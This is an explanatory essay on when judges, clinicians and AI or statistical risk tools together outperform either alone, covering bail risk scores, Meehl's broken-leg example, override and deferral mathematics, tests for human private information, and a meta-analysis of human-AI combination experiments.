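# When human judges and AI systems together outperform either alone, and how scarce legal data weaken that advantage

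## What it means for a human and an AI system to do better together

Judges, doctors and caseworkers increasingly see a model's prediction before they decide, and in most settings they may disregard it. Researchers study whether the person and the model together make fewer mistakes than the better of the two would make alone. Psychologists asked a similar question about clinicians and statistical formulas in the 1950s. Much of the later evidence comes from American criminal courts, where judges have used risk scores for decades and where some of the outcomes the scores predict, such as missed court dates and new arrests, are recorded.

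### A bail decision

In August 2018 police in Fayette County, Kentucky, arrested a man named Keith White for possession of cocaine and marijuana, two traffic violations and a gun charge. District Court Judge Megan Thornton had to choose between releasing him until his trial and holding him unless he could pay. She set bail at $7,500. White did not have the money and spent the next 83 days in jail, as McKay recounts in *Who decides?* (2025). The decision depended on a forecast of whether he would come back to court and whether he would commit a crime in the meantime. Kentucky has given its judges a formal risk assessment for such forecasts since 1976.

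McKay's account does not include White's score, so this example uses an invented defendant, scored under the points table that Kentucky used from March 2011 to July 2013. He has another case pending (7 points), a previous failure to appear on a misdemeanor charge (2), earlier misdemeanor convictions (2) and a history of drug abuse (2). His total is 13, the top of the "moderate risk" band. One more point, say for having no verified means of support, would have made him "high risk". The judge would have been told only the band. From June 2011, state law attached a recommendation of no money bail to the low and moderate bands, and no recommendation either way to the high band.

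The judge also sees the man in person. His sister may be in the courtroom, offering him a room and a lift to the hearing, or he may look sullen. The points table includes neither fact. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk assessment in criminal justice, puts this in symbols. The model's prediction is f(X), where X stands for recorded characteristics such as age, charges and criminal history. The judge's prediction is g(X, U, ε). U stands for facts that bear on the outcome but are missing from the data, such as expressions of remorse and a gang tattoo. The last term, ε, is noise from fatigue, demeanor, and cues that catch the eye but predict little or nothing. U is the judge's *private information* and the best reason to let her depart from the score, but she can have trouble telling it from ε.

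If she sets money bail for this defendant anyway, that is an *override*, a human decision that departs from the model's recommendation. A score alone may not amount to a recommendation. In the months just before the June 2011 law, 90 percent of Kentucky cases fell in the low or moderate bands, yet judges released the defendant without money bail in only 32 percent of those. Whether the other 68 percent were overrides depends on whether "moderate risk" counts as a recommendation to release without money bail. The economist Alex Albright, whose research McKay summarizes, found that the new recommendation raised lenient decisions by 50 percent for defendants just below the cut-off, although the scoring had not changed. Albright argues that this happened because judges could now share the blame with the legislature if a release went wrong.

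### Augmentation and complementarity

Studies compare the human deciding alone, the AI system alone (as if the court followed every recommendation), and the human deciding with the AI system's advice. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi stress that a result on one comparison does not settle the others. An AI system can outperform judges when evaluated alone and still change nothing in court if judges ignore it.

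*Augmentation* means that the human does better with the AI system than without it. *Complementarity* is stricter, requiring that the two together do better than either does alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, write this condition as L(pair) < min{L(human), L(AI)}, where L is the error that each makes on the same set of cases. Some researchers call complementarity *synergy*.

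The two standards can be far apart, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose two courts each handle 1,000 defendants, and someone knows the right decision for each defendant.

| Who decides | Wrong decisions | Share right |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 300 | 70% |
| Model alone | 200 | 80% |
| Judge with model, court A | 240 | 76% |
| Judge with model, court B | 180 | 82% |

Court B has both augmentation and complementarity, but Court A has only augmentation. Court A's judge makes 60 fewer mistakes with the tool than she would without it, but accepting every recommendation would have prevented another 40.

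The two courts' results differ because of the judges' overrides. In a yes-or-no decision, each override either corrects one of the model's mistakes or adds a new one. Say each judge overrides the model 100 times. In court A, 30 overrides correct mistakes and 70 add new ones, so the total rises from the model's 200 mistakes to 240 (200 − 30 + 70). In court B, 60 correct mistakes and 40 add new ones, so the total falls to 180 (200 − 60 + 40). So when both kinds of mistake count equally, a judge improves on the model only if more than half of her overrides are right. That is hard when the model is already right four times in five, and she can do it only if she can identify the cases the model gets wrong.

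Which standard matters depends on the choice being made. If the law forbids a court to let the model decide, augmentation measures what the court gains from having the tool. Complementarity measures whether the human's part in the decision reduces or increases errors. A tool vendor can truthfully report augmentation in a court where complementarity fails.

Ferrario and colleagues want to keep the concept of complementarity but list several weaknesses in it. It can only be established once the true answers are known, so it cannot help a judge with the case before her. It is also relative, so a poor judge and a poor tool can achieve it by performing slightly better together than either does alone. Because the definition is yes-or-no, it does not show how large the gain was or how much time and attention it took. Performance can also improve over all cases while getting worse for one group of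 defendants.

In bail cases, a mistake is visible when a judge releases someone who then disappears, but not when she detains someone who would have come back. Because Keith White spent his 83 days in jail, no record can show whether he would have turned up for trial. Statisticians use the term *selective labels* for data in which outcomes exist only for the cases decided one way. Because bail data have this problem, court files alone cannot fill in the column of wrong decisions in the table above.

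### Meehl and the broken leg

The question goes back to Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, and his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. Meehl collected the studies he could find that compared the forecasts of trained professionals with those of a simple statistical rule. There were sixteen to twenty, depending on how strictly one counts, and they covered outcomes such as success in training, recovery from mental illness and reoffending. In all but one, the rule did about as well as the professionals or better. These studies mostly compared professionals with rules, and left open how well professionals do when they see the rule's output before deciding.

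The same book contains the example that defenders of human discretion have cited ever since. A formula gives a high probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer then learns that he has just broken his leg. Any sensible person would drop the formula, because the broken leg decides the matter and the formula doesn't account for it. Broken legs are so rare that the data used to build the formula included few or none, so it has no term for them.

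In 1957, Meehl said that a clinician who disagrees with a formula should follow his own judgment if the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. Most of what a judge learns in a bail hearing is much less clear than that. The sister's offer of a room probably improves the odds that the defendant returns, but it is hard to know by how much, or whether the points for a verified address already count part of it. A judge who treats every such fact as a broken leg will override the formula often and, if Meehl was right about clinicians, usually make the decision worse.

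### What the risk tools take in and put out

A *risk assessment instrument* is a scoring tool that estimates the chance of an event such as rearrest or a missed court date. Two American instruments appear throughout the research.

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is a pretrial tool that the Arnold foundation, a private philanthropy, developed and released in 2013. It needs no interview and uses nine factors: the defendant's age, whether the current charge is violent, whether another charge was pending, and six items on past convictions, past failures to appear and past incarceration. It produces two scores from 1 to 6, one for failure to appear and one for new criminal activity, and a flag for violence. Many courts then use a local table to convert these into a release recommendation, so the same scores can lead to different recommendations in different counties.

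COMPAS, made by Northpointe (now Equivant), uses a much longer questionnaire of more than a hundred items, which staff fill in from the criminal file and an interview. The items cover work, housing, friends and attitudes as well as criminal history. The risk scales run from 1 to 10 and rank a person against a comparison group, so a 7 does not mean a 70 percent chance of rearrest. The company has published little about how it calculates the scores.

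Neither tool has much in common with a modern language model. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the PSA's weights seem to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers. They also report that outside attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest it is close to a weighted sum. They could find only one advanced machine-learning tool in use for this purpose, at Pennsylvania's parole board. Much of the courtroom evidence on "AI" and judges therefore concerns short formulas of a kind Meehl knew.

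### How to measure who does better

*Accuracy*, the share of predictions that are correct, can mislead when the event is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 released defendants are rearrested. A tool that predicts "no rearrest" for everybody is 95 percent accurate but useless. A second tool flags 100 people, 30 of whom are rearrested. It produces 70 *false positives* (people flagged but not rearrested) and 20 *false negatives* (people rearrested but not flagged), so its accuracy is 91 percent, lower than the useless tool's.

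The *F-score* corrects for this by taking the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged people who are rearrested, here 30 of 100. Recall is the share of rearrested people whom the tool flagged, here 30 of 50. The F-score is therefore 0.40, compared with zero for the tool that never flags anyone. Papers on predicting court rulings usually report an average of the F-scores for each class. In this example, the F-score for the large "no rearrest" class is 0.95. The *macro* average weights the two classes equally and gives 0.68, while the *weighted* average counts each class by its size and gives 0.92.

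All these figures depend on a threshold. A tool that outputs probabilities can flag people as high risk only after someone chooses a threshold, such as 20 or 45 percent. A lower threshold catches more of the people who will be rearrested but also flags more of those who will not. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that where to set it is a question of values, which cannot be settled with data.

*AUC*, the area under the curve, avoids that choice. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. One systematic review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite found values from 0.64 to 0.73 for six pretrial instruments. But AUC measures only the ranking. If a tool doubled all its probabilities, from 10 percent to 20 and from 30 to 60, its AUC would stay the same even though the probabilities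 would become badly wrong. Checking the tool's *calibration* would reveal that error. Of the people to whom a calibrated tool gives a 10 percent risk, about 10 percent are later rearrested. Few validation studies report calibration, although a judge who reads a probability off a screen depends on it more than on ranking.

It is also hard to compare a tool with a judge because a judge normally gives a yes or no instead of a probability, so she has one pair of error rates and no AUC. To compare the two fairly, a researcher has to set the tool's threshold so that it recommends detaining as many people as she does, or assign a weight to each kind of error.

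### Why courts face the question now

Judges have begun to use newer AI tools built on language models, but insist that they still make the decisions themselves. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues contacted a random sample of 502 US federal judges and received 112 responses in December 2025. More than 60 percent of respondents had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, most commonly for legal research, and 22.4 percent used one weekly or daily. Court administrators had not provided any AI training, according to 45.5 percent of respondents. These figures are rough because only 22.3 percent of the judges responded, and those with strong views on AI may have been more likely to do so. In spring 2026, Daniel Wu interviewed three judges for the Washington Post article *Judges are increasingly using AI to draft rulings and prepare for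 hearings*. All three said that they decide first and then use the tool to help with the draft. That may well be true, but nobody has measured whether judges who read an AI-generated chronology and list of weak points reach the same decisions as judges who don't.

*Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, obliges providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. The overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the output, and the design must help them stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to follow a model's advice even when other evidence shows it is wrong. For courts, the European Commission's *Administration of justice and democratic processes* classes a tool that drafts the reasoning of a judgment as high-risk, but not one that only searches the evidence and arranges it by date. These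 rules do not bind anyone yet, because an amending law of July 2026 moved the start for systems in law enforcement and the administration of justice from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products such as medical devices to 2 August 2028, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. Article 14 also sets no test of whether the overrides are right, so Court A in the table above could comply fully while its judge's overrides added 40 mistakes to the model's 200.

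## When theory says a combination can beat both of its parts

### The override condition

As courts A and B showed, a judge improves on a model in a yes-or-no task only if more than half of her overrides are right. How far her overrides move the accuracy depends on three numbers. Let *a* be the model's accuracy, *r* the share of cases in which the human overrides it, and *q* the share of those overrides in which the model was wrong. The overrides add *rq* to the accuracy and take away *r*(1 − *q*):

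accuracy of the pair = *a* + *r*(2*q* − 1)

If a judge overrides a model that is 80 percent accurate in 15 percent of cases, chosen at random, the model will be wrong in only 20 percent of the cases she overrides. Accuracy therefore falls to 0.80 + 0.15 × (0.20 − 0.80) = 0.71. To improve on the model, she has to pick cases where it errs more than 2.5 times as often as usual. If the model is 90 percent accurate, she has to pick cases where it errs more than five times as often as usual. A judge who improves on one model can therefore lower accuracy when the court buys a better one, even if her skill stays the same.

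One half is the right threshold only if both kinds of mistake cost the same. Say the model recommends release and the judge detains. If the model was wrong, she prevents a wrongful release, and if it was right, she causes a wrongful detention. Her overrides pay off on balance if *q* is greater than

cost of a wrongful detention ÷ (cost of a wrongful detention + cost of a wrongful release)

If a court considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful detention, the threshold for overriding toward detention is 20 percent, and the threshold for overriding toward release is 80 percent. Detention overrides are still not easy to justify, because a calibrated model that uses the same weighting recommends release only when it estimates the risk at below 20 percent. The judge has to find the defendants in that group whose real risk is above 20 percent.

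### Averaging numerical estimates

Some legal questions have a number for an answer, such as what a claim is worth or how many months a case will take. Here the human and the model can average their estimates. Assume that neither is systematically too high or too low. The model's errors have standard deviation σ_M, the human's have a larger standard deviation σ_H, and ρ is the *error correlation*, the degree to which the two go wrong on the same cases. If the average gives weight *w* to the model and 1 − *w* to the human, the variance of its error is

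*w*²σ_M² + (1 − *w*)²σ_H² + 2*w*(1 − *w*)ρσ_Mσ_H

When all the weight is on the model, shifting a little to the human changes the variance at the rate 2ρσ_Mσ_H − 2σ_M², which is negative only if ρ < σ_M/σ_H. So the best average beats the better source only if the error correlation is below the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. Above that limit, the formula gives the human a negative weight, and the result is no longer an average because it subtracts part of her estimate.

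With standard deviations of 1 for the model and 1.5 for the human, the limit is 0.67. With equal weights it is only 0.25.

| Error correlation | Best weight on the model | Typical error, best weights | Typical error, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 1.09 |
| 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.15 |

At a correlation of 0.5, the best weighted average is only 2 percent better than the model alone, and the simple average is 9 percent worse. Finding the best weight also requires records of past cases that include the human's estimate, the model's estimate and the true answer, and most courts don't have such records. Averaging can't remove a bias that the human and the model share, such as a tendency to undervalue injury claims.

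Ferrario (2026), in *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, expresses the same idea geometrically. When accuracy is measured by squared error, a weighted average improves on the AI if moving the AI's estimates toward the human's brings them closer to the truth.

### Reliance patterns in seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) extends the override condition to people who form their own view before they see the AI's. It describes each decision with three digits, for the human's first judgment, the AI's output and the final decision, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. This gives eight *reliance patterns*. In pattern 101, the human was right, the AI was wrong, and the human kept her answer. In 010, she was wrong, the AI was right, and she kept her answer.

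If the human never abandons an answer that she and the AI share, complementarity requires two things, and together they guarantee it:

- Pattern 101 must be more common than 010. This is the override condition again.
- Pattern 011, in which the human accepts a correction, must be more common than 100, in which the AI talks her out of a right answer.

People do sometimes abandon an answer they share with the AI. Pattern 110 is the number of times this made things worse, and 001 is the number of times it helped. In general, complementarity requires 101 minus 010 and 011 minus 100 to each exceed 110 minus 001. Both inequalities follow from the definition of complementarity once the patterns that appear on both sides cancel out, so they do not help a hospital predict whether a new tool will work.

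Campagner and colleagues applied the conditions to seven data sets from clinical studies published between 2022 and 2025. In all seven, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's output and then made a final decision. The last column of the table follows from the paper's counts of patterns 101 and 010.

| Task | AI | Clinician first | AI alone | Final decision | Overrides in which the AI was wrong |
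|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |
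| Spinal X-rays | real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |

All seven show augmentation, but only the last three show complementarity. In the other four, the AI was more accurate than the clinicians to begin with. Campagner and colleagues call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less willing to correct it.

Their counts suggest instead that clinicians in the four unsuccessful studies overrode the AI too often. These clinicians still corrected the AI's mistakes, keeping their answer about 85 to 91 percent of the time when they started out right and the AI was wrong. But they also kept their answer 59 to 84 percent of the time when they started out wrong and the AI was right, compared with only 23 and 19 percent in the colorectal and spinal studies. The problem is also partly arithmetic, because if the AI is more accurate, it is right in most disagreements, and a clinician who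 always keeps her own answer is bound to fail the override condition.

The paper does not present these results as a controlled test, and some of the counts are puzzling. Seven orthopedists reading 12 spinal X-rays should produce 84 decisions, but the table lists 288, and the MRI and ECG totals do not match either. Applying the method in court would also require a record of what the judge thought before she saw the score. Without that record, a researcher can count how often she overrode the score but not how often it changed her mind.

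### The no-free-lunch theorem

*A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (Peng, Garg and Kleinberg, 2024) proves that no rule that compares the judge's and the model's confidence can reliably prevent bad overrides, even if both are perfectly calibrated. One such rule is to follow whichever prediction is further from 50 percent. If the judge gives a 60 percent chance of rearrest and the model gives 30 percent, the pair would use the model's answer.

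Consider two more invented courts, each with 1,000 released defendants.

| Judge's estimate | Model's estimate | Defendants | Rearrested in court C | Rearrested in court D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 400 | 200 | 300 |
| 60% | 30% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 60% | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| 30% | 30% | 400 | 50 | 150 |

Both parties are calibrated in both courts. For example, the judge gives 500 defendants a 60 percent risk, and 300 of them are rearrested. If the judge and the model each predict rearrest whenever their own estimate is above 50 percent, each is right in 650 cases out of 1,000. If the more confident party decides each case instead, the predictions are right in 750 cases in court D, which is complementarity, but in only 550 in court C, which is worse than either party alone. Averaging the two probabilities gives the same results. The estimates are identical in the two courts,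 so nobody can use them to tell the courts apart.

The theorem covers every fixed rule that turns the parties' probabilities into a yes or no. Unless the rule essentially always follows the same party, it does worse than the least accurate party in some situation. The only exception is when a party is completely certain, because a calibrated party who gives a probability of 0 or 1 is never wrong and the rule can safely follow her. Following a party who gives 95 percent is not safe in the same way, because that probability may be badly off in the cases where the other party disagrees. Peng and colleagues suggest giving one party the decision and letting the other override only obvious errors, which is close to Meehl's advice about broken legs.

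This worst-case result shows that court C is possible, but not how common such courts are. Campagner and colleagues overstate the result when they cite it as showing that complementarity is generally impossible for rules based only on the parties' accuracies.

The theorem's assumptions fit real courts only in part. Judges rarely state probabilities, let alone calibrated ones, so they are worse placed than the theorem assumes. But a judge can examine why her prediction differs from the model's, while the rules in the theorem use only the two numbers. The theorem also assumes that nobody has learned from past disagreements. In court C, a clerk who kept track would soon notice that every defendant for whom the judge's and the model's predictions differed was rearrested. Predicting rearrest in all those cases would raise the number of correct predictions to 750.

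### When the human and the model know the same things

A judge who reads a defendant's file often sees the same facts that went into the score. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) study how this overlap affects a decision. In their model, there are many small, independent clues about an unknown quantity, and the human and the AI each average the clues they have. The *precision* of each estimate, which is one divided by the variance of its error, grows with the number of clues averaged. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the human also has.

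A human who knows how much their clues overlap with the AI's, and allows for it, always does better with the AI than either would alone. This fits the averaging formula, since in this model an average with the best weights beats the better source unless one party has all of the other's clues.

Few people allow for overlap that well. Amin and colleagues cite experiments, including one with radiologists, in which people treated related pieces of evidence as if they were independent. This is called *correlation neglect*. A judge does it if she sees a missed court date in the file, then sees a high score that already counts the missed date, and takes the score as confirmation. If τ₀, τ_H and τ_A are the precisions of the background knowledge, the human's estimate and the AI's estimate, and T is their sum, the expected squared error of someone who neglects correlation is

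1/T + 2λτ_A/T²

The second term is the penalty for overlap. Let the background knowledge and the human each have a precision of 1. With an overlap of 0.45, the pair outperforms both the human and the AI alone as long as the AI's precision is below 1.55. With an overlap of 0.67, the AI's precision has to be between 0.68 and 1.10, because a weaker AI makes the human worse and a stronger one does better alone. With an overlap above 0.75, no AI produces complementarity with this human.

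The gain can be small even inside the range. With an overlap of 0.67 and an AI precision of 0.9, the expected squared error is 0.488 for the pair, 0.500 for the human alone and 0.526 for the AI alone.

Amin and colleagues conclude that an improving AI will eventually do better alone if people never learn to use it better. This conclusion depends on the overlap staying constant as AI systems improve, which they derive by assuming that each new system draws its clues at random from the same pool. A system that gained the ability to read hearing transcripts would change the pool. They also assume that the human knows exactly how precise she and the AI are. They leave measuring overlap in real workplaces to future work, so nobody can yet say how much overlap there is in a particular court.

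Their paper also gives an example of how much independent evidence can add. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 percent of cases and wrongly flag 1 percent of healthy people. If only one flag is known, the patient has a 6.5 percent chance of having the disease, which may be too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and their errors are independent, the chance is 83 percent, whereas averaging their two separate estimates would still give 6.5 percent.

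The example matters for Ferrario's stricter definition of complementarity. He compares the pair with an oracle that picks the better of the two predictions in each case, rather than with whichever party is better overall. A judge who either follows the model or overrides it can at best tie with the oracle, since she always ends up with one of the two answers. In yes-or-no tasks, a combined probability that lies between the two inputs can't beat the oracle either, under the usual measures of error. Only a rule that can produce a probability higher or lower than both, as in the disease example, could do so. Court B would fail this test despite making 20 fewer mistakes than the model. But no court could use the oracle, because it requires knowing the outcome in advance, so the comparison with the better party is more helpful for deciding whether to use a tool.

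Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) claim in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* that there is a precise limit on the correlation between two parties' errors above which no rule that combines their answers and confidence can beat the better party. Their model assumes that each party's confidence comes from a bell-shaped signal, with a different average for each of the two possible answers. For two parties who are each right 80 percent of the time, they put the limit at 0.8.

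That number is unreliable. According to the paper, the formula is exact only near 50 percent accuracy. At 80 percent it gives a limit of 3.2, but a correlation can never exceed 1. The paper also states that more accurate parties need a lower correlation, whereas a limit equal to the accuracy would rise with it. The paper's predictions of team accuracy did correlate strongly with the results in two data sets of people and AI models labeling everyday images (0.94 and 0.91). This supports the general idea that shared errors hold a team back, but it does not show that the limit is right for judges or doctors.

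### Learning to defer

Courts C and D differ in who is right when the judge and the model disagree. *Deferral*, a rule that sends each case either to the human or to the model, can make use of that information if someone has recorded it. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, proposed training a model to do this:

1. Collect past cases with their recorded characteristics, the true outcomes and the human's decisions. The human may have used facts that are missing from the record.
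2. Set up two functions that use only the record. One predicts the outcome, and the other decides whether to pass the case to the human.
3. For every case, count the error of whoever decides it. If the model keeps the case, count the model's error, and if it passes, count the human's.
4. Adjust both functions together until the total error is as low as possible.

An older method, *rejection learning*, applies the same penalty each time the model passes a case to the human. The model therefore passes the cases it is most likely to get wrong, whether or not the human is any better at them. Suppose half of a court's cases are fraud and half are burglary. The model is right in 70 percent of the fraud cases and 80 percent of the burglaries, while the judge is right in 60 percent and 90 percent. Each is right in 75 percent of cases overall. Rejection learning would tend to pass the fraud cases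 to the judge, because the model is weaker there, and the court would be right in 70 percent of all cases. Learning to defer would pass the burglaries instead, and the court would be right in 80 percent.

The method works only if each party is better at something that the record reveals. Ferrario describes a 2022 result by Kate Donahue and colleagues that makes a similar point. Suppose the combined error in each type of case lies between the two parties' errors. The combination then cannot beat both parties if one of them is at least as good in every type, or if each party's error rate is the same across all types. Even when a best rule exists, it can be hard to find. According to Guo and colleagues, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag derived performance bounds for learned deferral in 2020, and a 2023 paper by Mozannar and others proved that finding the best pair of predictor and deferral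 rule is NP-hard, which means no known method can do it quickly in every case.

Madras and colleagues could not get good data on real decisions, so they simulated three kinds of human: an accurate one, a heavily biased one and an inconsistent one. They report that deferral made the whole system more accurate, fairer or both. But their simulated humans decide the same way no matter which cases they receive. A real judge who gets only the cases the model passes on might become more careful, or lose her sense of what an ordinary case looks like.

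Bail cases raise two further problems. Step 1 needs the true outcome for every defendant, which bail files lack because of selective labels. The model also makes the final decision in the cases it keeps, which many legal systems would not allow. A court could still use the passing rule to flag cases for the judge to examine more closely.

### Testing for private information

Before building a system that combines judges with a model, a court might want to know whether its judges have useful information that the model lacks. Comparing their accuracy won't show this, because a judge can have valuable private information and still do worse than the model if she weighs the rest of the evidence badly.

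*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for whether an expert uses information beyond the case record. The test pairs cases whose records are identical, or nearly so. For each pair, it flips a coin to decide whether to swap the expert's two decisions. It then counts the errors again, and repeats the process many times. If the expert knows nothing beyond the record, swapping should make no difference on average, because the two cases look the same to her. If her real decisions have fewer errors than almost all the swapped versions, she must be using something else.

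The researchers tried this on 3,617 patients with gastrointestinal bleeding who came to the emergency departments of three hospitals between 2014 and 2018. Physicians decided whom to admit. The researchers counted an admission as right if the patient needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding or died within 30 days, and a discharge as wrong if the patient died or came back within 30 days. They used the Glasgow-Blatchford Score, a points table with nine inputs, as the comparison.

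By this measure, the physicians were right in 55 percent of cases, while admitting everyone with a score above 7 would have been right in 79 percent. Yet in 1,000 pairs of patients with identical inputs, swapping the physicians' decisions would have added errors in 42 pairs and removed them in only 2. The physicians evidently knew something that the score left out. It may have been, for example, whether a patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely and are not among the nine inputs.

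The physicians' low accuracy partly reflects caution. They admitted 86 percent of patients and caught 99 percent of those who needed admission, while the cut-off at 7 caught 73 percent. Per 1,000 patients, switching to that cut-off would avoid about 350 unnecessary admissions but miss about 110 more people who needed care. If a miss is more than about three times as bad as an unnecessary admission, the physicians' decisions were better.

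The test shows that private information exists but does not estimate how much it could improve decisions. Only 44 of the 1,000 pairs were informative, because in the others the two decisions or the two outcomes were the same. The test also assumes that the decision does not affect the outcome, which is doubtful here because only admitted patients can receive urgent treatment in the hospital. The researchers argue that this problem is limited because a different specialist decides on the treatment and the data include patients who returned. The problem would be much worse in bail cases. Many defendants in Kentucky have identical points, so finding pairs would be easy, but the data on any defendant who spent the whole period in jail would be useless.

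Identical records are rare when the input is an image or a long document, so Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, group cases that look alike to every model in a chosen set and check whether the expert's opinion still predicts the outcome within each group. They tested eight AI models and three radiologists on chest X-rays from 500 patients, looking for partly or fully collapsed lungs. Overall, the radiologists did no better than the models. But for a group of 148 of the 500 patients, all eight models predicted a collapse for everyone, while the radiologists correctly identified some of the healthy patients. Within that group, the first radiologist recognized 42.9 percent of the healthy patients and still detected 84 percent of the real collapses.

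Even so, if the first radiologist had overridden the models in all 35 cases where she disagreed with them, she would have fixed 18 mistakes and added 17, a net gain of one case. The third radiologist would also have gained one, and the second would have lost nine. These counts are based on 106 patients with a collapse and 42 without, which match the published rates. The first radiologist's readings do improve the estimate of a patient's risk. The chance of a collapse was 49 percent when she saw none and 79 percent when she saw one. That could change a decision if false alarms are worse than missed collapses, but it makes almost no difference if both errors count the same.

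Two features of the X-ray study limit what it can show about judges. The radiologists saw only the images the models saw, so their advantage came from reading the images differently and not from private information. The "true" diagnosis was the majority opinion of five other radiologists, which may have favored human readers over the models.

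## What meta-analyses of experiments found

Theory shows that a human and a model together can outperform the better of the two, but not how often they do. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) addresses this question with a *meta-analysis*, a statistical summary that puts the results of many experiments on one scale and averages them.

They searched three databases for studies published between January 2020 and June 2023. An experiment qualified only if it measured the human alone, the AI alone and the two together. Of 5,126 papers, 74 passed, and these described 106 experiments. The tasks ranged from classifying images to predicting house prices and writing code. Many experiments tested several versions of a tool or used several measures of success, so there were 370 results, or *effect sizes*, to average. The statistical model grouped results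 from the same experiment because they are not independent.

### The size of the average effect

The common scale is *Hedges' g*, the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of scores among participants, with a small correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

On average, the combinations performed slightly worse than the better of human or AI alone, with an average g of −0.23 (95 percent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). If participants' accuracy on a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the combination would score 2.3 points below the better party, such as 77.7 percent instead of 80, and the interval would run from 0.7 to 3.9 points below.

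Human-AI combinations outperformed the human alone by an average g of 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74), or 6.4 points in the same example. Their average advantage over the worse of the two parties was 1.14. The typical combination therefore performed between the human and the AI, much nearer to the better one.

The results on complementarity also varied widely around the average, and real differences between studies, rather than chance, accounted for 97.7 percent of that variation. Among the 315 effect sizes from decision tasks scored by accuracy, the combination beat the better of the human and the AI alone in 140, or 44 percent.

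### Who was better to begin with

Vaccaro and colleagues then looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. The strongest association was with whether the humans or the AI did better alone.

| Experiments | Effect sizes | Combination against the better party | Combination against the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 370 | −0.23 | 0.64 |
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | 0.74 |
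| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | 0.65 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The two figures for "human better alone" should be identical, since the human is the better party in those cases. They differ because the regression estimates both groups jointly. When the researchers analyzed the groups separately, both figures were 0.39.

A 2023 experiment by Ángel Cabrera, Adam Perer and Jason Hong shows the contrast within one design. Participants saw a case and the AI's prediction, and some also read a description of how accurate the AI was on cases of that type. The interface, the pool of participants and the AI's accuracy were the same for each task.

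| Task | Human alone | AI alone | Human with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

To reach 90 percent on the birds, participants had to correct at least 17 of every 27 mistakes the AI made. On the reviews, they made the AI's answers worse. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI, but the experiment did not test this. The override condition explains part of the pattern because it is harder to meet when the model is more accurate.

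The overall average depends heavily on which tasks researchers chose. AI alone outperformed humans alone in about two-thirds of the effect sizes. The average effect was −0.54 where AI was stronger and 0.46 where humans were, so if each group had supplied half the effect sizes, the overall average would have been −0.04, practically zero. One of the paper's referees raised this issue in *Nature Human Behaviour*'s *Peer Review Information*, remarking that researchers tend to pick tasks on which AI performs well. For a court, the row that matches the relative strength of its own judges and tool matters more than the overall average.

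### Tasks and tools that resemble a court's

In a *decision task*, participants choose from a set of options or give a number, as a judge does when setting bail. In a *creation task*, such as drafting a text, they produce an open-ended answer. Combinations of humans and AI did worse on decision tasks than the better of the two alone. They did better on creation tasks, but that gain was not statistically significant by itself (confidence interval −0.09 to 0.48). The difference between the two kinds of task was significant.

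Some of the worst results came from conditions similar to those of a risk score. The average effect size was −0.59 for simple statistical models, compared with −0.02 for deep learning. It was −0.53 when the answer was a yes or no, and −1.08 when the data consisted of numbers, though the last average is based on only 24 effect sizes. Because these categories overlap, the averages cannot be added together or used to tell whether the type of model or the type of task caused the poor results.

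Explaining the AI's output and showing its confidence, two popular remedies, made no clear difference. Human-AI combinations averaged −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them. They averaged slightly better when people saw the AI's confidence (−0.12) than when they did not (−0.29), but chance could explain the difference.

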